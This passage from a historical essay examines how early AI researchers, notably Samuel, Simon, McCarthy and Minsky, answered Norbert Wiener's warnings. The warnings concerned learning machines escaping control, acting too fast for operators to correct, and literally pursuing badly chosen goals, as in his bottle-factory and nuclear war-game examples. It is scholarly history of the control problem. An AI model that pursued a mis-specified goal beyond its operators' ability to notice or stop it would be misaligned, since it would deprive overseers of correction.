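McCarthy's list of people who did not think in terms of programming is more useful for judging his motives. If the technical disagreement he described was real, it applied to all five men on the list, yet the organisers still wanted at least some of them at Dartmouth. The disagreement may explain why he did not call the new field cybernetics, but it cannot by itself explain why he treated Wiener differently from the others.

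## How the founders answered Wiener's warnings in print

In his *Science* article of May 1960, Wiener discussed Samuel's checkers program more than any other machine. Samuel, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop but was not one of the four founders, replied in the same journal about four months later.

### Wiener on jobs, goals and speed

Wiener's early warnings were largely about work. He predicted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that factories would abruptly and permanently stop needing people for purely repetitive tasks. He thought farm labourers were safer for the time being, because they had to cover a lot of ground and cope with varied crops and weather. In 1949 the editor of The New York Times asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, rejected the first draft and requested another, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

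Wiener (1960) also worried about machines that learn, as he explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article adapted from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He rejected a belief that he attributed, at the start of the article, to the man in the street: that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people drew from this belief, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

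Samuel's program had learned to beat him, so a machine could evidently do things its designer could not. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but argued that this could take them much longer than the machine takes to act, and that criticism is useless once the damage is done.

An off switch does not solve this problem by itself, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because the nerves do not signal the body's position. Similarly, a person can be able to stop a fast machine without knowing that it needs to be stopped.

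The rest of the argument concerns the machine's goal. Wiener compared automation to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200. A factory official brings him that sum as consolation, because machinery at the factory has killed his son. The father had not thought to ask that his son be safe. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

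Wiener also gave an everyday example, a bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but invented ones show how the goal and the delay combine. Suppose each bottle costs 5 cents to make and the owner can sell 60,000 a day.

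| Bottles made per day | Days before the owner finds out | Unsold bottles | Cost of unsold bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 1.2 million | $60,000 |
| 100,000 | 180 | 7.2 million | $360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 28.2 million | $1,410,000 |
| 60,000, because the program's goal includes sales | Any number | None | Nothing |

If the factory makes *r* bottles a day and sells *s*, each bottle costs *c*, and the owner takes *T* days to notice, the loss is *c*(*r* − *s*)*T*. A better goal would make *r* equal *s*, so the delay would not matter. Even with the bad goal, the loss is small if the owner notices quickly. The harm therefore depends on both the bad goal and the late correction, and a faster machine increases the loss from the same delay.

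The example illustrates the problem of goals better than the problem of speed. Six months is plenty of time for a person to react, and an owner who ignores the warehouse for that long is careless. Wiener's military example is better. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so its programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival, and in a real attack people would not have six months to notice the problem.

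Wiener repeated this argument in plainer words in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, less than a month before he died. He said that an automaton may give people what they ask for but "won't tell you what to ask for". He also suggested a better use for military computers than telling a commander when to push the button. They should work out what would happen if someone pushed it in many different circumstances, and identify when not to push it.

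Wiener's last book on the subject, *God and Golem, Inc.*, appeared the same year. In it he explained why games are a misleading guide to other uses of learning machines. Everyone can tell who has won a game of checkers, even if a player doesn't know how to win. Where people have no clear test of success, he wrote, a machine cannot learn a successful policy. He compared this situation to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules.

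In the book, Wiener also criticised people he called "gadget worshipers". He thought some of them liked machines because they could blame a machine for a dangerous decision. In a later passage, reprinted in The Marginalian (2019), he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves waiting on us.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply in *Science* on 16 September 1960 defended the belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of the argument:

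1. A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic and does not have a will.
2. Apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.
3. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also specified.
4. It cannot do anything more advanced until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
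5. Anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or else believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's third step was to account for learning. In his checkers program, for example, the programmer intends the program to win. Keeping pieces mobile would be a subsidiary intention, which the program might adopt through its learning rule because mobile positions tend to win.

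Samuel's fourth step was a reply to people who expected machines to improve themselves. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, reported that he too expected programs to one day modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But Samuel thought somebody would first have to show them how, and that this would take more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than the machine would have, so people would remain superior to machines.

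Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this very unlikely, because scientists knew so little about how the brain's cells are connected. He considered it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. If scientists did learn enough to build such a machine, he argued, they would also be better able to control it.

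Burck backed this up with an estimate, from unnamed sources, that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But he put the brain at 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices comes to about $10 billion. Although still a huge sum in 1964, that is about one hundred-millionth of the estimate.

### Whether it matters that machines have no will

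In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner tells a program to make as many bottles as possible, and it does. Every intention involved is the owner's or follows from the owner's, as Samuel said. A reader could therefore accept the first four steps of Samuel's argument and still expect the owner to go bankrupt.

In his remark about the genie, Samuel also missed Wiener's reason for the comparison. Wiener was interested in magic because it carries out wishes literally. Samuel's claim that a machine does only what people have instructed it to do would make machines just as literal, which supports Wiener's case for choosing the instructions carefully.

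Wiener had even denied that machines have a will. In a paper that Samuel dated to 1952, he wrote that their dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will". Samuel (1981) quoted the passage in a commentary on that paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He called the paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he thought Wiener had become much more alarmed.

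Samuel had some grounds for reading the 1960 article as a prediction that machines would rebel. Wiener wrote that learning machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. He compared them to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and said that the takeover foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. A slave who dominates his master has wishes of his own, so the comparison with slaves suggests that a machine might too. However, Samuel did not address the stronger part of the article.

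The best defence of Samuel is that he was right about responsibility. If a machine's intentions all come from people, then people are to blame when it does harm, and they should write a better program instead of worrying about a revolt. Wiener also wanted people to accept responsibility for what their machines did, as his remarks about gadget worshipers show. Moreover, programs in 1960 mostly played games and proved theorems, and a programmer could switch one off to study it. But blaming the owner does not help him find out about the bottles in time.

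In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener answered the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, though he did not mention Samuel's reply at this point. He agreed that in one sense the designer had built all the unexpected intelligence of Samuel's checkers program into it, but he denied that the designer must therefore have foreseen everything it would do. If Samuel had foreseen it all, Wiener argued, he should have been able to beat the program easily, but after a day or so of learning it beat him fairly consistently. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again with some further study.

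Wiener imagined a program that scores moves by how much they improve its command of the board, its mobility and its number of pieces, with weights of 9, 4 and 4. If one move gains a point of command and another gains two points of mobility and one of pieces, the first scores 9 and the second 12, so the program plays the second. If learning changes the weights to 10, 3 and 2, the scores become 10 and 8, and it plays the first. The programmer built in the rule that changed the weights, but might not have foreseen the new weights or the move.

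This also weakens Samuel's claim that people will stay in charge because they have to understand more than their machines. Samuel understood his program's learning method, and the program still beat him. He told Burck that it used no information or techniques unknown to people, and won because it could do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel found this reassuring, but Wiener had already argued that a machine need not be more intelligent than people to escape their control, since it may act too fast for them to follow.

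The last step of Samuel's argument would have persuaded few of the founders. Newell and Simon accepted the alternative he considered absurd. According to Burck, they thought people were no more or less determinate than computers, and that genes program a person at birth. Simon believed that a finite and determinate set of laws could explain the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person. Newell and Simon could not have used Samuel's reason for thinking Wiener was wrong, though they might have had others.

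### Simon on automation and unemployment

Simon answered Wiener's warning about unemployment at length, as part of a wider debate about automation. By the middle of the century, journalists, social scientists and policymakers were discussing the subject widely, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". Simon disagreed with predictions of this kind in his essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960) and his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965).

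In the 1965 book he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He still expected people to have jobs, because of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, their lead would be larger at some tasks than at others, and it would make economic sense to use them where it was largest.

Simon's 1960 essay gave the example of a computer that is a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. A firm that moves the computer from dictation to arithmetic for an hour loses a hundred hours of a stenographer's work and gains a thousand hours of a bookkeeper's. So it will use the computer for arithmetic and hire people for dictation. Simon expected fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, with no overall shortage of jobs.

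This is a good answer to the fear that people will have nothing useful to do, but it leaves open how much they will earn. If a firm can rent the computer for $200 an hour, it will pay a stenographer at most $2 an hour, because the computer takes a hundred times as much dictation an hour. If the rent falls to $20, the firm will pay at most 20 cents. Cheaper computers also make goods cheaper, so 20 cents may buy more than it did, and Simon expected rising productivity to raise real wages. Comparative advantage alone does not determine whether they will rise, because that depends on how scarce the machines are and what happens to prices.

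Wiener had been worried about pay since *Cybernetics*. He told U.S. News & World Report that muscle power had already lost its value, since a person could no longer produce enough physical energy in a day to pay for food. He thought society would have to stop valuing people by the jobs they do. Simon would have said that people had moved from muscle power to other kinds of work, and would move again. The two men disagreed about economics, which is enough to explain why Simon was less worried, whether or not he was avoiding Wiener.

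Simon's argument does not apply to Wiener's worry about goals. Comparative advantage helps a firm decide which tasks to give a machine, but it assumes the firm knows what it wants the machine to do.

### McCarthy, Minsky and the Dartmouth proposal

No direct reply by McCarthy or Minsky to Wiener's warnings has come to light from Wiener's lifetime. They may have made one, since a talk, a letter to an editor or a newspaper interview is easy to miss. They had little time to answer *God and Golem, Inc.*, which came out in the year Wiener died, but they had almost four years to answer the *Science* article.

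Minsky came closest in his 1961 footnote about Samuel's reply, but he did not discuss badly chosen goals there. Burck quotes him as believing that the coming era would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Wiener had used similar language to describe a catastrophe, but Burck presents Minsky as one of the optimists and does not report that he was worried.

There is less evidence about McCarthy. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave his reasons for avoiding Wiener but did not mention the warnings. He was willing to argue publicly about the dangers of computers in the 1970s, when he replied at length to the MIT critic Joseph Weizenbaum. But he was a famous professor by then, so this is weak evidence of what he would have done in 1960.

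The Dartmouth proposal came five years before Wiener's *Science* article, but well after *Cybernetics*, in which he had warned about unemployment and war. The proposal's fifth topic of seven was self-improvement. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this were worth further study, and that it might be possible to study the question abstractly. The main text mentions no danger, from self-improvement or anything else.

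This omission should not be given too much weight, because the passage on self-improvement is three sentences long and scientists seeking money for a summer meeting do not usually dwell on what could go wrong. But the organisers could easily have listed the control of a self-improving machine as an eighth topic if they had found the problem interesting. One of them, Shannon, had also considered a military use of the kind that Wiener feared. AI Impacts' *Early Views of AI* records that in 1950 he listed machines for making strategic decisions in simplified military operations among developments possible in the immediate future.

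Among their colleagues at MIT, Robert Fano came closest to replying. He had been on McCarthy's mailing list in 1956 and now directed Project MAC, a large computing project. In the same issue as its interview with Wiener, U.S. News & World Report asked Fano whether to halt computer technology before it was too late. He answered that trying to stop it would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. He said a computer, like a knife, could be dangerous in irresponsible hands.

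Wiener agreed that there was no going back, and compared the knowledge of how to build computers to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But Fano's knife is a poor comparison for Wiener's purposes, because a knife stops cutting when its owner puts it down, while the bottle factory, whose owner means no harm, keeps running.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation. *Science* was one of the most widely read scientific journals in the United States, Samuel answered the article there, and Minsky read Samuel's answer. Other people were raising similar concerns. Burck described an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who warned that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They argued that people should work out what they want from machines before relying on them for such decisions. Burck thought this warning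 one-sided but said that only fools would ignore it. He interviewed or quoted Newell, Simon and Minsky for his own article, but reported no comment from any of them on the warning. He did not mention Wiener, though he was writing months after Wiener's death and opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, one of Wiener's favourite examples.

The kind of problem the founders worked on is a better explanation. In chess, checkers and logic, the goal is exact, so it is clear whether a program has won the game or proved the theorem. Newell and Simon wanted a program to adapt its behaviour to its goal and measure its own progress, but they took the goal as given. A researcher could work on such problems for years without seeing a program do what it was told and produce the wrong result. Wiener had noticed that goals are exact in games, but thought this would not hold for war or business.

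Researchers also had reasons to calm the public. Burck wrote that many of them shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it stirred up irrelevant emotions. IBM, Samuel's employer, may have been more concerned about this than most, if McCarthy was right that it stopped its AI research partly to protect its image. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts who said electronic brains were no threat to man's world.

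Samuel was probably not speaking only for IBM, because he went on denying the danger for two decades. In the first sentence of the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, when Wiener was dead and could no longer embarrass IBM, Samuel still thought Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified.

In that late commentary, the most personal of these replies, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". If Samuel already thought this in 1960, he might have been more likely to read Wiener as predicting a rebellion than as making an argument about bottles. But in the known parts of his 1960 reply, Samuel discusses what machines can do and doesn't mention Wiener's character. He may have formed his opinion of Wiener later, or because he thought the argument was so plainly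 wrong.

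## Comparison cases that test the personal explanation

Samuel's late remark about Wiener's "obsession" leaves open whether researchers were cool toward him in particular or toward anyone who said such things. Wiener's own case cannot settle this, but it can help to compare him with people who resembled him in most ways and differed in one important way. Because people never differ in only one way, these comparisons can narrow down the explanations but cannot prove one of them.

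### John von Neumann

Von Neumann is the closest match to Wiener. He was also a famous mathematician more than twenty years older than McCarthy. In a review of Steve Heims's double biography of the two men, McCarthy (1980) recounted that they often met in the late 1940s to discuss computers and the brain, and that they organised meetings together. McCarthy thought von Neumann's general theory of automata had been no more successful than cybernetics, and that both had done worse than Turing's approach of programming computers.

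McCarthy disagreed with von Neumann's approach but still wanted him at Dartmouth. The organisers suggested him in June 1955, and McCarthy wrote in 1980 that everyone had "great hopes for a contribution from von Neumann", who was already too sick. McCarthy was reviewing a book about von Neumann and Wiener, but he did not say whether anyone had hoped for a contribution from Wiener.

McCarthy's descriptions of the two men suggest a reason. He wrote that von Neumann was popular because he was willing to listen to other scientists, clarify their ideas and often solve their problems. He thought von Neumann might have done more original work if he had been less helpful. He described Wiener as "inclined to pontificate" and said Wiener valued some of his own contributions more highly than many others did. This is the closest McCarthy came to explaining why he would not have wanted Wiener as a guru,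 and he wrote it eight years before he used that word.

McCarthy was not hostile to Wiener in the review. He called Wiener's contributions to mathematics outstanding and his autobiography usually very objective. He also mentioned "Wiener stories" about Wiener's constant need for reassurance, which again suggests that he knew Wiener mainly by reputation.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Von Neumann had designed computers and had personally encouraged McCarthy, so he was a more natural guest regardless of his manners. He also favoured a strong American military position and contributed to the hydrogen bomb, while Wiener refused to work on military problems after the war. The comparison therefore shows that technical disagreement cannot fully explain McCarthy's attitude, but it does not show whether the rest was due to Wiener's manner, his politics or his distance from computers. It gives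 no sign of personal avoidance by Minsky, who said he disagreed with both men and used little of either's work in his publications.

### McCulloch and Ashby

McCulloch and Ashby called their work cybernetics, as Wiener did, and shared much of his outlook. Both were still welcome at Dartmouth, so the label evidently didn't keep people out.

Minsky, at least, was not put off by a grand manner, since he enjoyed McCulloch's lofty way of addressing even a small group. If the founders avoided Wiener for personal reasons, his standing may have mattered more than his manner. The public thought of cybernetics as Wiener's subject, so a newcomer could argue with Ashby about the homeostat without seeming to rebel against the head of the field.

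Pitts is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because he was not a public figure and the organisers seem to have passed over him too. Another difficulty is that Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was also its best-known critic of automation, so the founders of AI may have been avoiding him because of that criticism.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum's case helps separate these possibilities because he was a critic but not a guru. In 1966, as a computer scientist at MIT, he created what The Guardian (2023) calls the first chatbot, a program that played a psychotherapist. People treated it as an empathic companion, which disturbed him and led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was close to McCarthy in age, wrote programs himself and had founded no rival science. Like Wiener, he warned the public about computers and objected to military uses of research.

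Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book's main theme to a short argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, put it:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some parts of human experience.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

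McCarthy wrote a hostile review of the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, which he sent to McCarthy that April, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had repeatedly traced the book to "new left" politics. McCarthy had also warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called this tactic indecent, then went through the five main points that McCarthy had found in the book.

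| McCarthy's summary of the book | Weizenbaum's reply |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans | He saw no limit to a computer's intelligence, but it would learn from different experiences, so in some human affairs it would always be alien |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | Yes. Psychotherapy by computer would encourage patients to see themselves as objects |
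| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world | Any system of thought gives a poor view of the world if people treat it as the only legitimate one |
| Science is not the sole or main source of knowledge | People rarely rely on science for their most important decisions, or to know who their parents are |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | He would call very few people bad, but the Defense Department was bad on the whole |

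They also disagreed about the Defense Department's speech recognition project. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that the department wanted the technology to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum answered that he had said the department's aim was an automated battlefield, and had himself predicted that governments and other large organisations would use the results for snooping.

McCarthy reviewed the book again for Physics Today in January 1977. He was still scornful, accusing Weizenbaum of using "the 1960's technology of moralistic invective". But this time he acknowledged that Weizenbaum set limits on computers only for tasks that required understanding humans. He may have learned this from the reply, although Weizenbaum (1976) had complained in September that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his original review. In a letter to the magazine, *Book-review complaint* (1977), the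 physicist Daniel Greenberger said it was "letting the wolf tend the sheep" to choose a reviewer whose own work the book criticised.

McCarthy's main complaint in *Physics Today* was that Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up some hypotheses and experiments because they were "obscene", not because they were dangerous or would not work. This implies that McCarthy would have accepted danger as a proper reason. He also granted that full success in AI would present society with "a bewildering collection of options". Wiener's argument in *Science* was entirely about danger, so McCarthy's complaint about Weizenbaum does not apply to it.

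McCarthy commented on Wiener's social concerns in his 1980 review. He wrote that Wiener had expected automatic factories to replace most manual labour before 1970, perhaps because he did not see how hard some of the programming problems were, and that Wiener had worried about the resulting unemployment but "had few concrete proposals". McCarthy was addressing the substance of Wiener's concerns, and events partly support him. Stephan notes that automated factories arrived more slowly than Wiener forecast and without huge bursts of unemployment. But McCarthy did not mention Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals, which does not depend on any forecast about factories. His review covered two books in four pages, though it included Wiener's views on military secrecy.

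Two other Stanford scientists responded to Weizenbaum more mildly. Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who helped lead an AI project there, disliked the book's attacks on colleagues and thought its claims about what machines could never do were statements of personal faith. But he agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wire-tapping irresistible. He also wrote that people should not trust a complex program merely because they thought they had designed it intelligently, since such a program becomes an experiment that only experience can validate. On this point he was much closer to Wiener than to Samuel, who had trusted programmers to stay ahead of their programs.

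Buchanan wrote that Wiener had raised "the same concerns" in less inflammatory books and articles, and he cited *God and Golem, Inc.* He preferred Wiener's answer, which was to continue research but give people the tasks that belong to people and computers the tasks that belong to computers. This led him to ask programmers how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and how it could make its limitations clear.

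In 1976 Buchanan, a researcher at McCarthy's own university, could recommend Wiener to his readers as the reasonable critic. But Wiener was calm and had been dead for twelve years, which made him easier to praise than Weizenbaum, who was attacking Buchanan's colleagues. Buchanan also exaggerated how alike the two critics were. Both feared that people would hide behind machines they did not understand, but Weizenbaum mainly argued that some tasks are wrong for a computer even if it does them well, while Wiener worried more about machines that do exactly what people ask. Buchanan's questions help with the fear they shared, but a program can explain its reasoning perfectly and still have the wrong goal.

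The milder reviews probably reached fewer people. Lederberg noted in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that the New York Times Book Review had accepted his piece but, as far as he knew, never printed it. Anyone who judged AI researchers by the review in Physics Today would have underestimated how open some of them were to criticism.

Weizenbaum's case shows that McCarthy could be harsh with critics other than Norbert Wiener, but not that he would have been as harsh with anyone who raised social concerns. Weizenbaum had criticised colleagues by name and asked scientists to abandon some lines of research, and Wiener did neither in his *Science* article. McCarthy was also writing just after the Vietnam War, when arguments about military research had divided American universities, so his politics in 1976 are a poor guide to what he felt about Wiener in 1955.

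### Wiener's warnings within cybernetics

If the name "artificial intelligence" cut researchers off from Wiener's warnings, those who kept the name "cybernetics" should have made more use of them. There is some sign that they did. In a review of Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), Benjamin Peters mentions research secrecy, workplace injustices and the treatment of the environment as concerns that follow from Wiener, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and other cyberneticians.

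But most of the later work went in other directions. British cyberneticians such as Ashby were mainly interested in psychiatry and the brain, according to the sociologist Andrew Pickering, whose history is summarised in *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022). Another British cybernetician, Stafford Beer, turned to management and designed a system called Project Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Some social scientists developed "second-order" cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system under study. Stephan adds that most engineers went on using feedback theory after the 1950s but dropped the word "cybernetics".

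The American Society for Cybernetics began in 1964, the year Wiener died. Auerbach reports in Issues in Science and Technology that the Central Intelligence Agency created it out of fear of a "cybernetics gap", which he calls ironic given Wiener's pacifism. Using Wiener's word "cybernetics" clearly did not commit anyone to his politics.

None of these accounts mentions a later cybernetician who worked on the problem of machines that faithfully pursue badly chosen goals, but they are short summaries of a large subject, so somebody may well have done so. If nobody did, this warning fared no better in cybernetics than in artificial intelligence, and McCarthy's choice of name explains little of its neglect.

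The name could still have affected how many people read Wiener. Cybernetics was shrinking in the 1960s, while AI was attracting students, money and large computers. If the founders had called their subject cybernetics, Wiener would have been the founder of those students' field, and more of them would probably have read him. But they might have read him for his mathematics and skipped his warnings, as many engineers seem to have done.

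### Military money

McCarthy explained the growth of AI in the United States by its funding. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the field would have grown much more slowly if it had depended on committees of physicists, biologists and other established scientists. Instead it got support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new branch of the Defense Department with new money to spend.

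McCarthy gave much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who sat on an Air Force advisory board around 1960. Licklider argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the basic science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office with a budget for this research if he would run it, and he and his successors counted AI as part of the basic science.

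ARPA's support had a large effect at Stanford. According to *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973), ARPA began by supporting six people there in June 1963. Ten years later the laboratory had 128 members, about two-thirds of whom got at least part of their support from ARPA.

This money gave researchers a reason to keep quiet about Wiener's warnings. One of his main examples in 1960 was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Licklider argued for funding AI because it would help the armed forces build better command systems. A laboratory director who publicly agreed with Wiener would have cast doubt on the purpose of his own funding. But no known document shows a founder reasoning this way, and McCarthy at times said that the Defense Department's money came without conditions. Searson disputes McCarthy's account, arguing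 that Stanford's choice of projects was inseparable from military interests.

Military money explains the silence about Wiener's warnings in the 1960s better than it explains the name "artificial intelligence" or the workshop's guest list. McCarthy chose the name and held the workshop years before ARPA supported him. A researcher looking for a grant in 1955 would also have had little reason to avoid the word "cybernetics", since Stephan, drawing on Kline, says that proposals mentioning it were in great favour during the 1950s. The military did not shun the word later either, since Peters mentions that ARPA had a Cybernetics Technology Office.

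It also suggests a political motive, separate from dislike of Wiener or disagreement about how to build machines. A researcher who thought military work was right, or at least acceptable, could disagree with Wiener's politics, as McCarthy did in later life. In his 1980 review, McCarthy complained that Heims had used loaded adjectives and other unfair methods to present Wiener as moral and von Neumann as immoral. It is unknown whether he already felt this way in 1955.

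### Artificial intelligence as a brand

The historian Thomas Haigh offers an explanation that does not depend on any quarrel. In his column in Communications of the ACM, he describes artificial intelligence as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to connect their work to lofty goals, win research support and strengthen their position within computer science. The brand took in several existing lines of work, including automata theory and neural networks. It competed with other names, such as "Mechanization of Thought Processes", the title of the 1958 symposium at Teddington.

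Haigh shows that the boundaries of AI as a brand often had little to do with the content of the work. In 1968 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for planning their robot's route by finding a short path between two points. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method, but only A* counted as AI, because Dijkstra was not working on AI. Linear programming, a central technique of operations research, never got the label either, although it is also useful for making complicated decisions.

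This can be explained without supposing that anyone avoided Dijkstra. If useful methods could fall outside AI merely because their inventors worked elsewhere, some of cybernetics could have too. The founders were also in a strong position to say what counted as AI. Haigh notes that all four were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

Haigh's account works best for the 1960s, when there was a field to defend. In 1955 McCarthy had only a proposal and three co-signers, and he was still inviting cyberneticians. He wanted a name that would get attention, which fits the idea of a brand. But he could also have wanted to avoid Wiener, since a young man who called his project cybernetics would have promoted Wiener's brand.

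Branding also only partly explains the neglect of Wiener's warnings. It can explain why AI researchers left out analog devices, but not why they left out a concern that applies equally to digital programs. Haigh's description of the field's shared task is more helpful. Researchers set out to program things that people did well and computers did badly, and no amount of progress on that task would answer Wiener's question about goals.

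### Historians on Wiener's personality

Historians disagree about how much Wiener's personality mattered, partly because they are explaining different events. Kline focuses mostly on ideas and disciplines. According to Searson, he attributes the split between AI and cybernetics to disagreements over symbolic versus continuous systems and over psychology versus neurophysiology. In Auerbach's summary of *The Cybernetics Moment*, there was no concerted move against cybernetics, which later faded because its leading figures died and younger researchers had less sympathy for it. This reasonably explains the decline, but it cannot explain the choice of a new name in 1955, when Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby were all alive.

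Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman put Wiener's character and family life at the centre of their biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005). They trace his 1951 break with McCulloch's group to an accusation, which they believe his wife invented, that members of the group had seduced his daughter. In their view, the break did great harm to cybernetics. If so, a private matter had weakened the field from inside four years before McCarthy named artificial intelligence. But their evidence about personality mostly concerns Wiener and the people closest to him, not the founders of AI.

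These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wiener could have lost his closest collaborators through a personal disaster while younger people left cybernetics for technical reasons. Kline also addresses McCarthy's motives. Peters notes that Kline reports the impersonal part of McCarthy's explanation, which was that the Dartmouth organisers invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics.

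Haigh and Paul Edwards, an earlier historian whom Searson also summarises, both explain the boundaries of AI without referring to Wiener's personality. Edwards contrasts the cyberneticians' aim of building a brain in hardware with the AI researchers' aim of building a mind in software, and connects the growth of AI to the military's wish to integrate people with machines. Neither account rules out a personal motive, since a historian of institutions has little reason to look for one.
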